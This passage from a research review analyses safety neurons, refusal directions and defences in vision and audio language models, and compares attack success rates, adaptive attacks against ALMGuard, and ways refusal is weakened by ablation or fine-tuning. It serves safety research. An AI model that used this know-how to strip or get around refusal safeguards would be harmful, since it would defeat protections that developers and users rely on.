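| VITA-1.5 | Shared core | 46.5% | 50.5% | 35.8% |

The random control shows that the choice of units matters. Switching off the core alone also produces most of the effect of switching off the longer image list. In Qwen, switching off the whole list raised attack success on LinguaSafetyBench from 29.7% to 59.1%, and switching off only the core raised it to 52.1%, about three quarters of that increase. In VITA-1.5, the core accounted for 16.8 points of the 17.7-point increase.

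There is less evidence for audio, because Yu and colleagues give no separate figure for it. The 45.2% is an average over text alone, text with an image, text with audio, and all three together. Every image and audio request also included text, so some of the sharing may depend on the text.

A bigger problem is how the researchers built the lists. Because attacks can suppress safety neurons, they preceded every harmful request in the search with a written instruction saying that the request was unsafe and the model should decline. They gave no such instruction with the harmless requests. A neuron that merely responds to the instruction would therefore rank high for harmful text, images and audio, and end up in the core. The masking tests show that the core influences refusal, but not that the three lists would have overlapped as much without the instruction. Li and colleagues avoided this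 problem by using only harmful requests that the model refused without one.

In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) report even more sharing. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the safety neurons for harm in the text and for harm in the image overlapped by about 70% to 80% within each of ten languages. Two random lists, each containing 3% of the neurons, would share about 3% of their members. But both kinds of request combined an image with text and included a written instruction to refuse, and they differed only in where the main harm lay. The overlap should therefore be higher than it would be between text alone and images.

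The overlap between languages was lower, at about 55% to 60% among French, Spanish and German, and 30% to 40% between Chinese and the European languages. The lists probably contain many neurons that respond to the language itself, since translating the requests should have little effect on a list of only harm or refusal neurons. The study shares three authors with *SafeNexus* and uses nearly the same method, so it is not independent support.

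### Why both can be right

| | Li and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a neuron | One channel of an attention or feed-forward output | One hidden unit of a feed-forward layer |
| What puts it on the list | Patching it alone lowers refusal | It is highly active on harmful inputs and less so on harmless ones |
| Harmful image inputs | Pictures with a neutral question | Pictures with a request and an instruction to refuse |
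| Length of the image list | 0 to 9 neurons | Up to 3% of the units in each layer |

The difference in how neurons are selected probably matters most. Suppose that refusing harmful images depends on 400 neurons, and that switching off any one of them lowers the refusal rate by a tenth of a point. A test of single neurons would find none of them, because an effect that small can't be distinguished from the noise in the controls. A search by activity could select most of them, and switching off all the selected neurons could lower the refusal rate by up to 40 points. Researchers studying the same model would then conclude from the first method that it has almost no visual safety neurons, and from the second that it has many. Li and colleagues allow for this, since they call visual safety diffuse rather than absent at the level of single neurons.

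A search by activity has the opposite weakness because it always returns a list of units, whether or not they affect refusal. Masking the whole list at once cannot show which units affect refusal.

The two studies also used different data. Yu and colleagues' safety tests used pictures that combined generated scenes with written key words, and models refuse harmful words in an image much as they refuse harmful text. An image list built from such inputs could overlap heavily with the text list because the model is reading words in both cases. This is less likely in the other study, which used a neutral question and ordinary photographs. The studies also tested different models, and nobody has run both searches on the same one.

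The two studies agree more than their summaries suggest on whether text and images share safety neurons. Switching off neurons found with text alone lowered refusals of harmful scenes by 20 points, and the shared core accounted for most of the effect of switching off the image list. Both results are consistent with text and images having a common route to refusal, with the rest of the visual contribution spread thinly over many neurons.

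### Discarding the neurons that harmless inputs use

Switching off the shared core in Qwen2.5-Omni barely changed OmniBench accuracy, which went from 48.0% to 48.2%. Yu and colleagues had already excluded every unit that ranked high on harmless inputs, so the low overlap with competence is partly a result of how they selected units. The accuracy result therefore doesn't prove that safety and competence use different neurons.

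Suppose a layer has 10,000 units, and the lists of units most active on harmful and harmless inputs each contain 300, with 200 in common. Removing the shared units from the safety list leaves 100 with no overlap, although two thirds of the original list also appeared on the harmless list. The unchanged accuracy shows that the remaining units can be switched off without impairing the tasks tested. However, some of the shared units may be necessary for both refusal and ordinary tasks. Switching off only the shared units would test this directly, and the paper does not report how many there were.

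The experiments by Shi and colleagues have the same limit, because the researchers first excluded from the safety neurons any that harmless inputs activate. Switching off the remaining safety neurons raised attack success from 19.6% to 58.4% when the harm was mainly in the text and from 30.7% to 51.2% when it was mainly in the image. Scores on multilingual arithmetic and visual skills stayed within about a point of those with random neurons switched off.

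One of their results does contain indirect evidence about overlap, though they present it differently. Across the ten languages, those with more safety neurons had lower attack success, with a correlation of −0.81 for harm in the image and −0.70 for harm in the text. The harmful list had the same length $K$ in every language before deletion. The number of safety neurons left in a layer is therefore

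$$|B| = K - |H \cap N|$$

and a language has more safety neurons exactly when its harmful and harmless lists overlap less. Put this way, the model complied with fewer harmful requests in languages where harmful and harmless inputs activated more distinct neurons. Ten languages cannot show that the overlap is the cause. Languages with more training data might have both better refusals and more distinct activity.

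### Adjusting safety and utility neurons together

Pan and colleagues, who worked only with text models, listed safety neurons and utility neurons separately and then adjusted both. To score a hidden unit for safety, they recorded its activation on a harmful question alone, $v_0$, and on the same question with attack text added, $v_1$. They then moved the activation gradually from one value to the other and added up the effect on the probability $P$ of a safe reply:

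$$C = (v_1 - v_0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P\big(v_0+\alpha(v_1-v_0)\big)}{\partial v}\,d\alpha$$

For utility, they used a similar gradient score based on good answers to harmless questions. They then took the highest-scoring units across all layers for each list and trained scaling factors that strengthen or weaken those units' activity.

With 500 utility neurons, lengthening the safety list from 500 to 2,000 neurons raised refusals of attack requests from 41.3% to 83.7%. The model also refused more harmless requests, and its replies contained less information. Lengthening the utility list alone also raised refusals of attacks, but by less. The researchers think it plausible that some neurons store knowledge for both safety and utility.

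Training could also explain this result. It adjusted the scaling factors for both lists together to improve safety and utility at once, so it could have made a neuron contribute to refusal when it had not before. The result is therefore only weak evidence that safety and utility share neurons in the original model.

Counting the neurons that appear on both lists is a more direct measure, provided one compares the count with chance. Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose layers the researchers analysed, has 32 layers of 14,336 hidden units, or 458,752 in total. Two random lists of 2,000 would share

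$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 2{,}000}{458{,}752} \approx 9$$

neurons, and two random lists of 500 would share about half a neuron.

That figure could be higher for random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer as the real ones. The safety neurons were most common in layer 13 and the utility neurons in layer 31, but both occurred in every layer. No layer held more than 205 of the 2,000 safety neurons, so the expected overlap of such random lists is at most $205 \times 2{,}000 / 14{,}336$, or about 29. A count well above 29 would be evidence that safety and utility share neurons.

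Even then, the shared neurons might not do anything specific to safety and utility. Some neurons strongly affect almost any output, so a gradient score will select them for any behaviour. A third list, for an unrelated behaviour such as writing in rhyme, would show how many of the shared neurons are of this kind. Switching off only the shared neurons would be an even better test, because it would show whether refusal and competence both fall.

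### Safety subspaces in the weights

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, make the strongest case that safety and competence are entangled. They studied five text models from the Llama and Qwen families and asked whether safety training changes the weights along directions specific to safety.

They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version. For each weight matrix, they then found the directions along which the difference was largest. The top $k$ of these, the columns of $U_k$, span the candidate safety subspace. Next they trained the safe model further, on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change $\Delta$ that lay inside the subspace:

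$$\tilde{\Delta} = U_k U_k^{\mathsf T}\Delta$$

The share of the change that fell inside the subspace was the same for harmful training and maths training, and no larger than for random subspaces of equal size. A subspace specific to safety should have contained most of the change from harmful training and left most of the change from maths training outside. Both kinds of training had more effect on behaviour when restricted to the subspace than when restricted to random directions. Maths training improved maths more, and harmful training did more harm.

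In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on a mix of four fifths maths and one fifth harmful answers. Before training, it had 47% accuracy in maths and a harmfulness score of 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. Unrestricted training raised these to 60% and 2.16. Keeping the top half of the alignment directions gave 55% and 1.80, while keeping the same number of random directions gave 52% and 1.68. Both maths accuracy and harmfulness were therefore slightly higher with the alignment directions than with the random ones.

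The researchers also tried to filter out the harm by removing the part of the mixed change that lay inside the subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy. Removing the alignment directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

Ordinary alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, which could explain why its largest directions are useful for many tasks. To check this, Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the tests with base models that they had trained only on safe replies. The results were the same, which makes that explanation much weaker.

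They then compared the subspaces of different weight changes directly. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ contain perpendicular unit vectors spanning the main directions of two changes, $k_V$ and $k_W$ in number, the overlap is

$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\|Q_V^{\mathsf T}Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

The overlap score is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random subspaces of 100 directions in a space of 4,096 would score about 0.02. All the pairs scored above chance, but harmful training overlapped more with maths training than with alignment training, which pushes safety in the opposite direction. In the models trained only on safe replies, the closest pair was maths and safety.

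These results are good evidence against a safety subspace among the largest weight changes. They are compatible with the finding that about 88 neurons control much of text refusal, because switching off neurons shows what a trained model uses, while the weight experiments show what changes during further training. A model could refuse through a few neurons and still learn both maths and harmful behaviour by changing the same broad set of weights. The subspaces were also large (most tests kept at least a quarter of all directions), so the tests could have missed a narrow safety component inside them.

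Ponkshe and colleagues extend their conclusion to activations, where it is less convincing. They compared the main directions of activations on maths problems with those on two sets of harmful prompts. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the maths problems. The researchers take this as evidence against a distinct region for harm.

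But the overlap score compares only which lines the activations lie along, not where on those lines they fall. If every harmful prompt had an activation near +3 on one axis and every harmless prompt had one near −3, the two groups would span the same subspace and score a perfect 1, but a model could still tell them apart by sign. A high overlap score is therefore compatible with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, which depends on the difference between the two groups' average activations.

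## Defences that assume safety and task features can be separated

A defence that strengthens refusal and leaves the rest of a model alone is a practical test of whether safety and task features can be separated. If refusal has its own features, strengthening it should barely reduce the model's competence. The protection should also survive an attacker who knows about it, because such an attacker can often work around a defence that relies only on a quirk of the input. Over-refusal must be measured separately, since a defence can appear to do little damage simply because the harmless test questions don't resemble harmful ones.

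### ALMGuard against altered sound and altered wording

Jin and colleagues tested ALMGuard against six attacks on four audio models. ALMGuard adds a trained pattern to the sound, limited to selected mel bands on three of the models. Three of the attacks add a sound to the spoken request, and the other three work through its wording or context. The table gives average attack success over the four models. For comparison, it includes plain noise and a prompt containing two example refusals.

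| Attack | No defence | Plain noise | Example refusals | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added sound, AdvWave | 53.5% | 15.0% | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| Added sound, AdvWave-P | 68.5% | 22.4% | 27.7% | 7.8% |
| Added sound, not used in training | 29.3% | 15.4% | 20.2% | 1.9% |
| Rewording | 39.1% | 35.5% | 24.7% | 26.3% |
| Persuasion, not used in training | 41.2% | 42.9% | 32.4% | 36.0% |
| Misleading context, not used in training | 18.3% | 21.2% | 2.3% | 10.9% |

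ALMGuard cut the average success rate of the sound attacks by about 91%, but that of the other three attacks by only 26%. Its protection carried over to a sound attack it had not been trained on, but much less to persuasion. On Qwen2-Audio, persuasion succeeded 47.6% of the time without the defence and 46.2% with it, a difference of two requests out of 145.

The signal in these bands therefore seems to affect how readily a model refuses, or to disrupt a fragile attack sound, more than it conveys what a request means. A fixed pattern contains no information about which requests are harmful. Jin and colleagues similarly explain that they trained the pattern mainly to trigger acoustic shortcuts, and that it does not target the intent behind a request.

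LLaMA-Omni is a partial exception. ALMGuard lowered the success rate of reworded requests on that model from 40.9% to 12.8%, while noise lowered it only to 36.2%. Rewording adds no attack sound to disrupt, so ALMGuard's pattern must have made the model refuse more. It is unknown whether LLaMA-Omni also refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous, though a retrained ALMGuard did cause over-refusal in Qwen2-Audio.

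Jin and colleagues also used LLaMA-Omni to test ALMGuard against an attacker who knew the defence. The AdvWave attack succeeded 78.1% of the time with no defence and 2.9% of the time against ALMGuard. When the attacker accounted for ALMGuard's protective pattern, the success rate was about 66%, only 11.9 points below the undefended rate. All five alternative defences did worse, with success rates above 70%.

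This does not rule out separate safety bands, since an attacker could leave those bands alone and overpower refusal through others. But it means that even in the model with the best evidence for a safety shortcut, most of the protection depended on the attacker not knowing the pattern. The main results for the other safety defences below do not include an attacker who knows the defence, so their low attack rates are a best case for how they would do against one.

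### Steering that spares harmless speech

*SARSteer*, presented at ICML 2026, works on the activations of audio models. It first runs 100 harmful spoken requests through a model, with and without the written sentence "I cannot assist with that." The difference between the two average activations gives a refusal vector $\hat{v}$ that comes from text, although the requests are spoken.

Adding $\hat{v}$ directly made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The developers therefore took 100 harmless spoken requests and found the ten directions along which their activations varied most. With these directions as the columns of $U$, the method removes the part of $\hat{v}$ that lies among them and adds a small multiple of the rest to each activation $h$:

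$$\hat{v}_{\perp} = (I - UU^{\mathsf T})\,\hat{v}, \qquad h' = h + 0.1\,\hat{v}_{\perp}$$

If harmless requests varied only along the first of three axes and $\hat{v}$ were (3, 4, 0), the method would subtract the first component and steer along (0, 4, 0). But it adds the same vector to every request, so harmless requests move as far as harmful ones. The subtraction preserves differences among harmless requests but doesn't keep them in place. If the method affects harmful requests more than harmless ones, that must be because of where the requests start or how later layers respond.

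On Qwen2-Audio, harmful answers to one set of spoken requests fell from 51.6% to 10.8%. The score on AIR-Bench, a general audio test marked from 1 to 10, rose slightly, from 7.43 to 7.53. For over-refusal, the developers rewrote each harmful request as a similar harmless one, such as how to obtain an official bank statement instead of how to fake one. They scored both kinds together:

$$\text{BRR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + R_{\text{harm}} - R_{\text{safe}}\right)$$

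Here $R_{\text{harm}}$ and $R_{\text{safe}}$ are the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. The balanced score rose from 70.2% to about 80%, so the gap between the two rates widened from about 40 points to about 60. With a 60-point gap, a model could still refuse up to 40% of the harmless requests. On a second set of pairs, the score stayed level (85.2% before and 85.0% after), although harmful answers fell from 2.9% to 0.6%.

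On the same pairs, a defensive prompt raised refusals of harmless lookalikes from 21.6% to 63.6%, but it lowered the AIR-Bench score only from 7.43 to 7.31. That score barely reflects the added refusals because most AIR-Bench questions are so far from anything harmful that a much stricter model still answers them.

Yu and colleagues later tested SARSteer on other models to compare it with their own defence. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it raised the refusal rate on OKTest, a set of harmless prompts, from 41.3% to 59.3%. In VITA-1.5, it left most attack rates almost unchanged. Different settings might have worked better, but the OKTest result suggests that removing the harmless-speech subspace does not reliably prevent over-refusal.

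Making steering conditional on the request can work much better. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to adjust a vision-language model's activations so that the model declined questions outside a permitted subject. Refusal therefore depended on topic rather than harm. Without a mechanism to protect permitted questions, the model refused 97.0% of permitted questions and 95.0% of forbidden ones. With a gate and training to leave activations for permitted questions unchanged, it refused 0.5% of permitted questions and still refused 95.0% of forbidden ones.

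Yang and colleagues also argue that steering at later text positions can dominate the combined representation and suppress the image's contribution. They therefore trained the network to match the change in activations that the image alone would cause when the model should refuse. If they are right, a defence could preserve performance on text but make the model worse at using images, including those that should lead it to refuse, and a text-only benchmark would not reveal the problem.

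### Strengthening neurons and moving representations

Yu and colleagues built two defences, together called SafeNexus, on the small core of neurons they had linked to safety in text, images and audio. The first triples those neurons' activity whenever the model runs. The second fine-tunes only the weights feeding into them, less than 0.05% of the backbone's parameters. Multiplying activity has an advantage over adding a fixed vector because it changes little when a safety neuron is barely active on a harmless request.

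Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, trained three audio models to move harmful and harmless requests apart. They used 700 harmful spoken questions and 700 harmless rewrites. From the average difference between harmful questions, asked with an instruction to refuse, and their harmless versions, they kept the parts that most raised the probability of the opening word "I", as in "I'm sorry". If the result is $\Delta$ and $f_0(x)$ is the original final activation for a request $x$, the training target is

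$$f_{\text{target}}(x) = \begin{cases} f_0(x) + \Delta & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful} \\ f_0(x) - \Delta & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless} \end{cases}$$

Penalising changes to the weights helps preserve the model's other abilities. The table shows each score before and after the defence. The task score is accuracy on OmniBench for SafeNexus and the AIR-Bench score for the reshaped models.

| Defence and model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Task score |
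|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNexus activity, Qwen2.5-Omni | 29.1% → 8.3% | 41.3% → 42.0% | 48.0% → 49.0% |
| SafeNexus tuning, Qwen2.5-Omni | 29.1% → 4.6% | 41.3% → 41.0% | 48.0% → 49.5% |
| SafeNexus activity, VITA-1.5 | 27.7% → 6.8% | 20.0% → 23.0% | 35.7% → 36.3% |
| SafeNexus tuning, VITA-1.5 | 27.7% → 1.6% | 20.0% → 19.7% | 35.7% → 36.7% |
| Reshaping, Qwen-Audio | 56.7% → 7.5% | 1.1% → 2.5% | 6.03 → 5.43 |
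| Reshaping, Qwen2-Audio | 28.1% → 5.9% | 1.3% → 2.1% | 6.86 → 6.83 |
| Reshaping, Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0% → 2.1% | 1.7% → 2.2% | 5.59 → 5.53 |

Over-refusal rates can't be compared between the two studies. Before any defence, Qwen2.5-Omni refused 41.3% of one set of harmless requests and 1.7% of the other, so the second set is probably much easier. Changes within each study are more informative, and they are small.

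SafeNexus also reports a control in which tuning an equal number of random neurons lowered harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni from 29.1% to 21.0%, a third of the reduction from tuning the core. Much of the benefit therefore depends on which neurons Yu and colleagues chose. But the harmful training requests came from the same benchmark as these test requests, which probably inflates the measured benefit of tuning. On a different set of spoken attacks, tuning lowered the attack success rate from 39.8% to 15.4%, while tripling activity lowered it to 9.7%.

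Reshaping reduced competence most in Qwen-Audio. This model initially mixed harmful and harmless questions in one cluster and lacked basic safety training, while the other two models already refused many harmful requests. Strengthening an existing separation may reduce competence less than creating one, although three models are too few to establish this.

The choice of harmless training examples also affects over-refusal. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio only on the first word of its replies, over-refusal was 16.6% with unrelated harmless questions and 10.1% with harmless rewrites. Unrelated questions let a model distinguish harmful from harmless requests by vocabulary. The researchers did not test their reshaping method against adversarial audio attacks, and its focus on the first word could be a weakness.

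Kumar, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multimodal Safety via Conditional Decoding*, separate the decision about whether to refuse from the writing of the reply. Their method, CASA, trains a model to produce a token meaning "safe" or "unsafe" before it writes anything else. An added attention layer attends to the whole request and adjusts the probabilities of those two tokens. The model then bases its reply on the token it produced.

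In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, CASA lowered the attack success rate from 37.7% to 9.2% on a set of image attacks and from 81.3% to 2.3% on an audio attack. For attacks on the opening of the reply, the rate fell from as much as 84.7% to zero. The training questions were all text, so the model must have applied some of what it learned about harmful text to images and audio.

However, the verdict token alone was not enough to stop the audio attack, which still succeeded 61.9% of the time without the added attention layer. CASA therefore supports the claim that developers can build a separate safety step more strongly than the claim that the original model had one.

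With CASA, the model's perception score on the visual test MME rose from 1,097 to 1,621. Ordinary safety fine-tuning also raised it, to 1,435, so much of the gain may have come from further training in general. Human judges rated CASA's answers to harmless questions as equal to or better than the original model's significantly more often than chance. But the main results don't include a refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a mistaken verdict would do the most damage.

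### When the answer is a box

All of these tests ask for an answer in words, but some vision-language models can also reply with a point or box on the image, which a robot or program may act on. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair shared an image and intent, but one asked for a written answer and the other for a location.

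All five models refused less often when asked for a location than when asked for a written answer. On requests involving direct harm, the average refusal rate was 62.9% for written answers and 19.4% for locations. A model could understand a request well enough to find the target and still not refuse. A model can also recognise harm in an input and still not refuse it. VisionReasoner-7B produced written reasoning in favour of refusal on 64.5% of requests involving social stereotypes, but its final answer marked a target on more than 99% of them.

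The researchers fine-tuned the backbones of two models and froze their vision encoders and projectors. The training data combined 120 to 300 refusals, well over a thousand harmless requests and 1,548 ordinary location tasks. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, including a version whose safety examples required only written answers. MOSSBench contains harmless requests that can trigger refusal, and PointArena measures how well a model finds objects.

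| Measure | Original | Full training | Written safety examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, direct harm, written answer | 78.0% | 92.9% | 86.5% |
| Refusal, direct harm, location | 9.7% | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Refusal, social stereotypes, location | 15.0% | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| Refusal, robot safety, location | 4.9% | 68.9% | 3.0% |
| Over-refusal, MOSSBench | 15.3% | 24.7% | 27.3% |
| Competence, PointArena | 65.5% | 65.4% | 65.9% |

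Refusal rose sharply without any loss in the ability to find objects. It also rose on the robot-safety requests, a kind of harm absent from training. However, over-refusal on MOSSBench increased by 9.4 points, and for VisionReasoner-7B it rose from 2.3% to 13.0%.

However, this separation depended on the harmless examples in training. Without the harmless requests that guard against over-refusal, the model refused every harmless location request in the stereotype test. When the researchers removed all training on coordinates, PointArena accuracy fell to 6.7%. Training on a few hundred refusals can disrupt ordinary tasks unless it also includes examples of requests the model should answer.

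Shayegani and colleagues examined what changed inside the models by placing each request on a text refusal direction, where the average harmless text request is at 0 and the average harmful one is at 1. Before training, harmful location requests were near 0. Training moved them towards 1, and moved them further than harmful requests for written answers, while the matched harmless requests stayed near 0. This is consistent with a selective change in refusal, but the researchers did not ablate the direction, so the movement may accompany the new refusals without causing them.

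### Safety losses that task scores miss

If developers can strengthen refusal without changing a model's competence, refusal can also weaken while competence stays the same. One of the comparison methods in SARSteer added the average harmless activation minus the average harmful one. With this method, Kimi-Audio's harmful answers rose from 15.6% to 72.4%, while its AIR-Bench score barely changed, from 7.20 to 7.21.

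The developers take this as a sign that speech activations are a poor basis for steering. A simpler explanation is that the vector points from harmful to harmless, so adding it amounts to subtracting a refusal direction, which should reduce refusal, given Arditi and colleagues' results. The second method's result is harder to explain. Its vector pointed from harmful requests the model answered to ones it refused, but harmful answers on Qwen2-Audio still rose from 51.6% to 90.8%. The AIR-Bench score again hardly changed, from 7.43 to 7.44.

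Training can have the same effect by accident. Roh and Houmansadr (2026) found that fine-tuning audio models on harmless data can weaken refusal. A developer might adapt a model to transcribe medical dictation, see the word error rate improve and release the model without knowing that it now answers harmful requests. Ponkshe and colleagues found a possible reason in text models, where maths training and harmful training changed many of the same directions in the weights.

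Even training on safe replies can weaken refusal. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on safe answers to 1,400 spoken questions, some harmful and some harmless. The rate of harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 34.0% on tests that combined speech with text, and from 13.1% to 24.0% on text alone. Refusals of harmless questions fell from 1.7% to 0.3%, so a developer who checked only over-refusal would have seen an improvement.

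A safety test can also miss the loss of refusal if it covers only one kind of answer. In Shayegani and colleagues' version with only written safety examples, refusal of direct harm improved for written answers but fell from 9.7% to 1.8% for answers that gave locations, while the PointArena score stayed level. After any fine-tuning, developers therefore need to test refusal separately for each kind of input and output that users can choose, along with task performance.

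### Concentrating safety or spreading it

SafeNexus strengthens a compact group of neurons, which is also a convenient target for anyone who wants to remove refusal. *SafeNeuron* (Yu et al., 2026) describes a method that instead finds neurons important for safety and suppresses them during safety training, which pushes the model to spread refusal over other neurons.

Spreading refusal across many neurons would probably make it more resilient to damage. It would also make refusal harder to remove by editing a few weights. Gemma-4-31B shows that a model can refuse this way, since it refused most harmful pictures without relying on any single neuron that Li and colleagues could detect.

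But spreading refusal over many neurons does not necessarily spread it over many directions. Suppose 100 neurons contribute equally to one refusal signal. Switching off five removes 5% of the signal, but ablating the one direction along which all 100 act together removes all of it. A model trained in this way could resist neuron removal but remain just as vulnerable to the directional ablation that Arditi and colleagues used. It could also be vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmless data, which changes many weights at once.

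Spreading a safety mechanism across the network also has drawbacks. A developer can triple the activity of a compact group, inspect it, or restore it after fine-tuning. Correcting a diffuse mechanism requires changing more of the network, which is more likely to disrupt other tasks. In Pan and colleagues' study, for example, over-refusal followed the broad safety edit.

A further step is to tie refusal to competence by making refusal and understanding depend on the same features. Anyone who removed refusal would then also damage the model, and ordinary benchmarks would reveal the loss. But over-refusal would be hard to fix, because weakening refusal would also weaken understanding. More training could also break the tie, since a model can relearn a task without relearning to refuse.

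Concentrating safety features looks like the better choice for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company controls the weights and can test refusal after every change. The case for spreading them out is stronger when anyone can download and edit the weights, but the benefit still depends on whether refusal survives direction ablation, further training and the loss of individual neurons.
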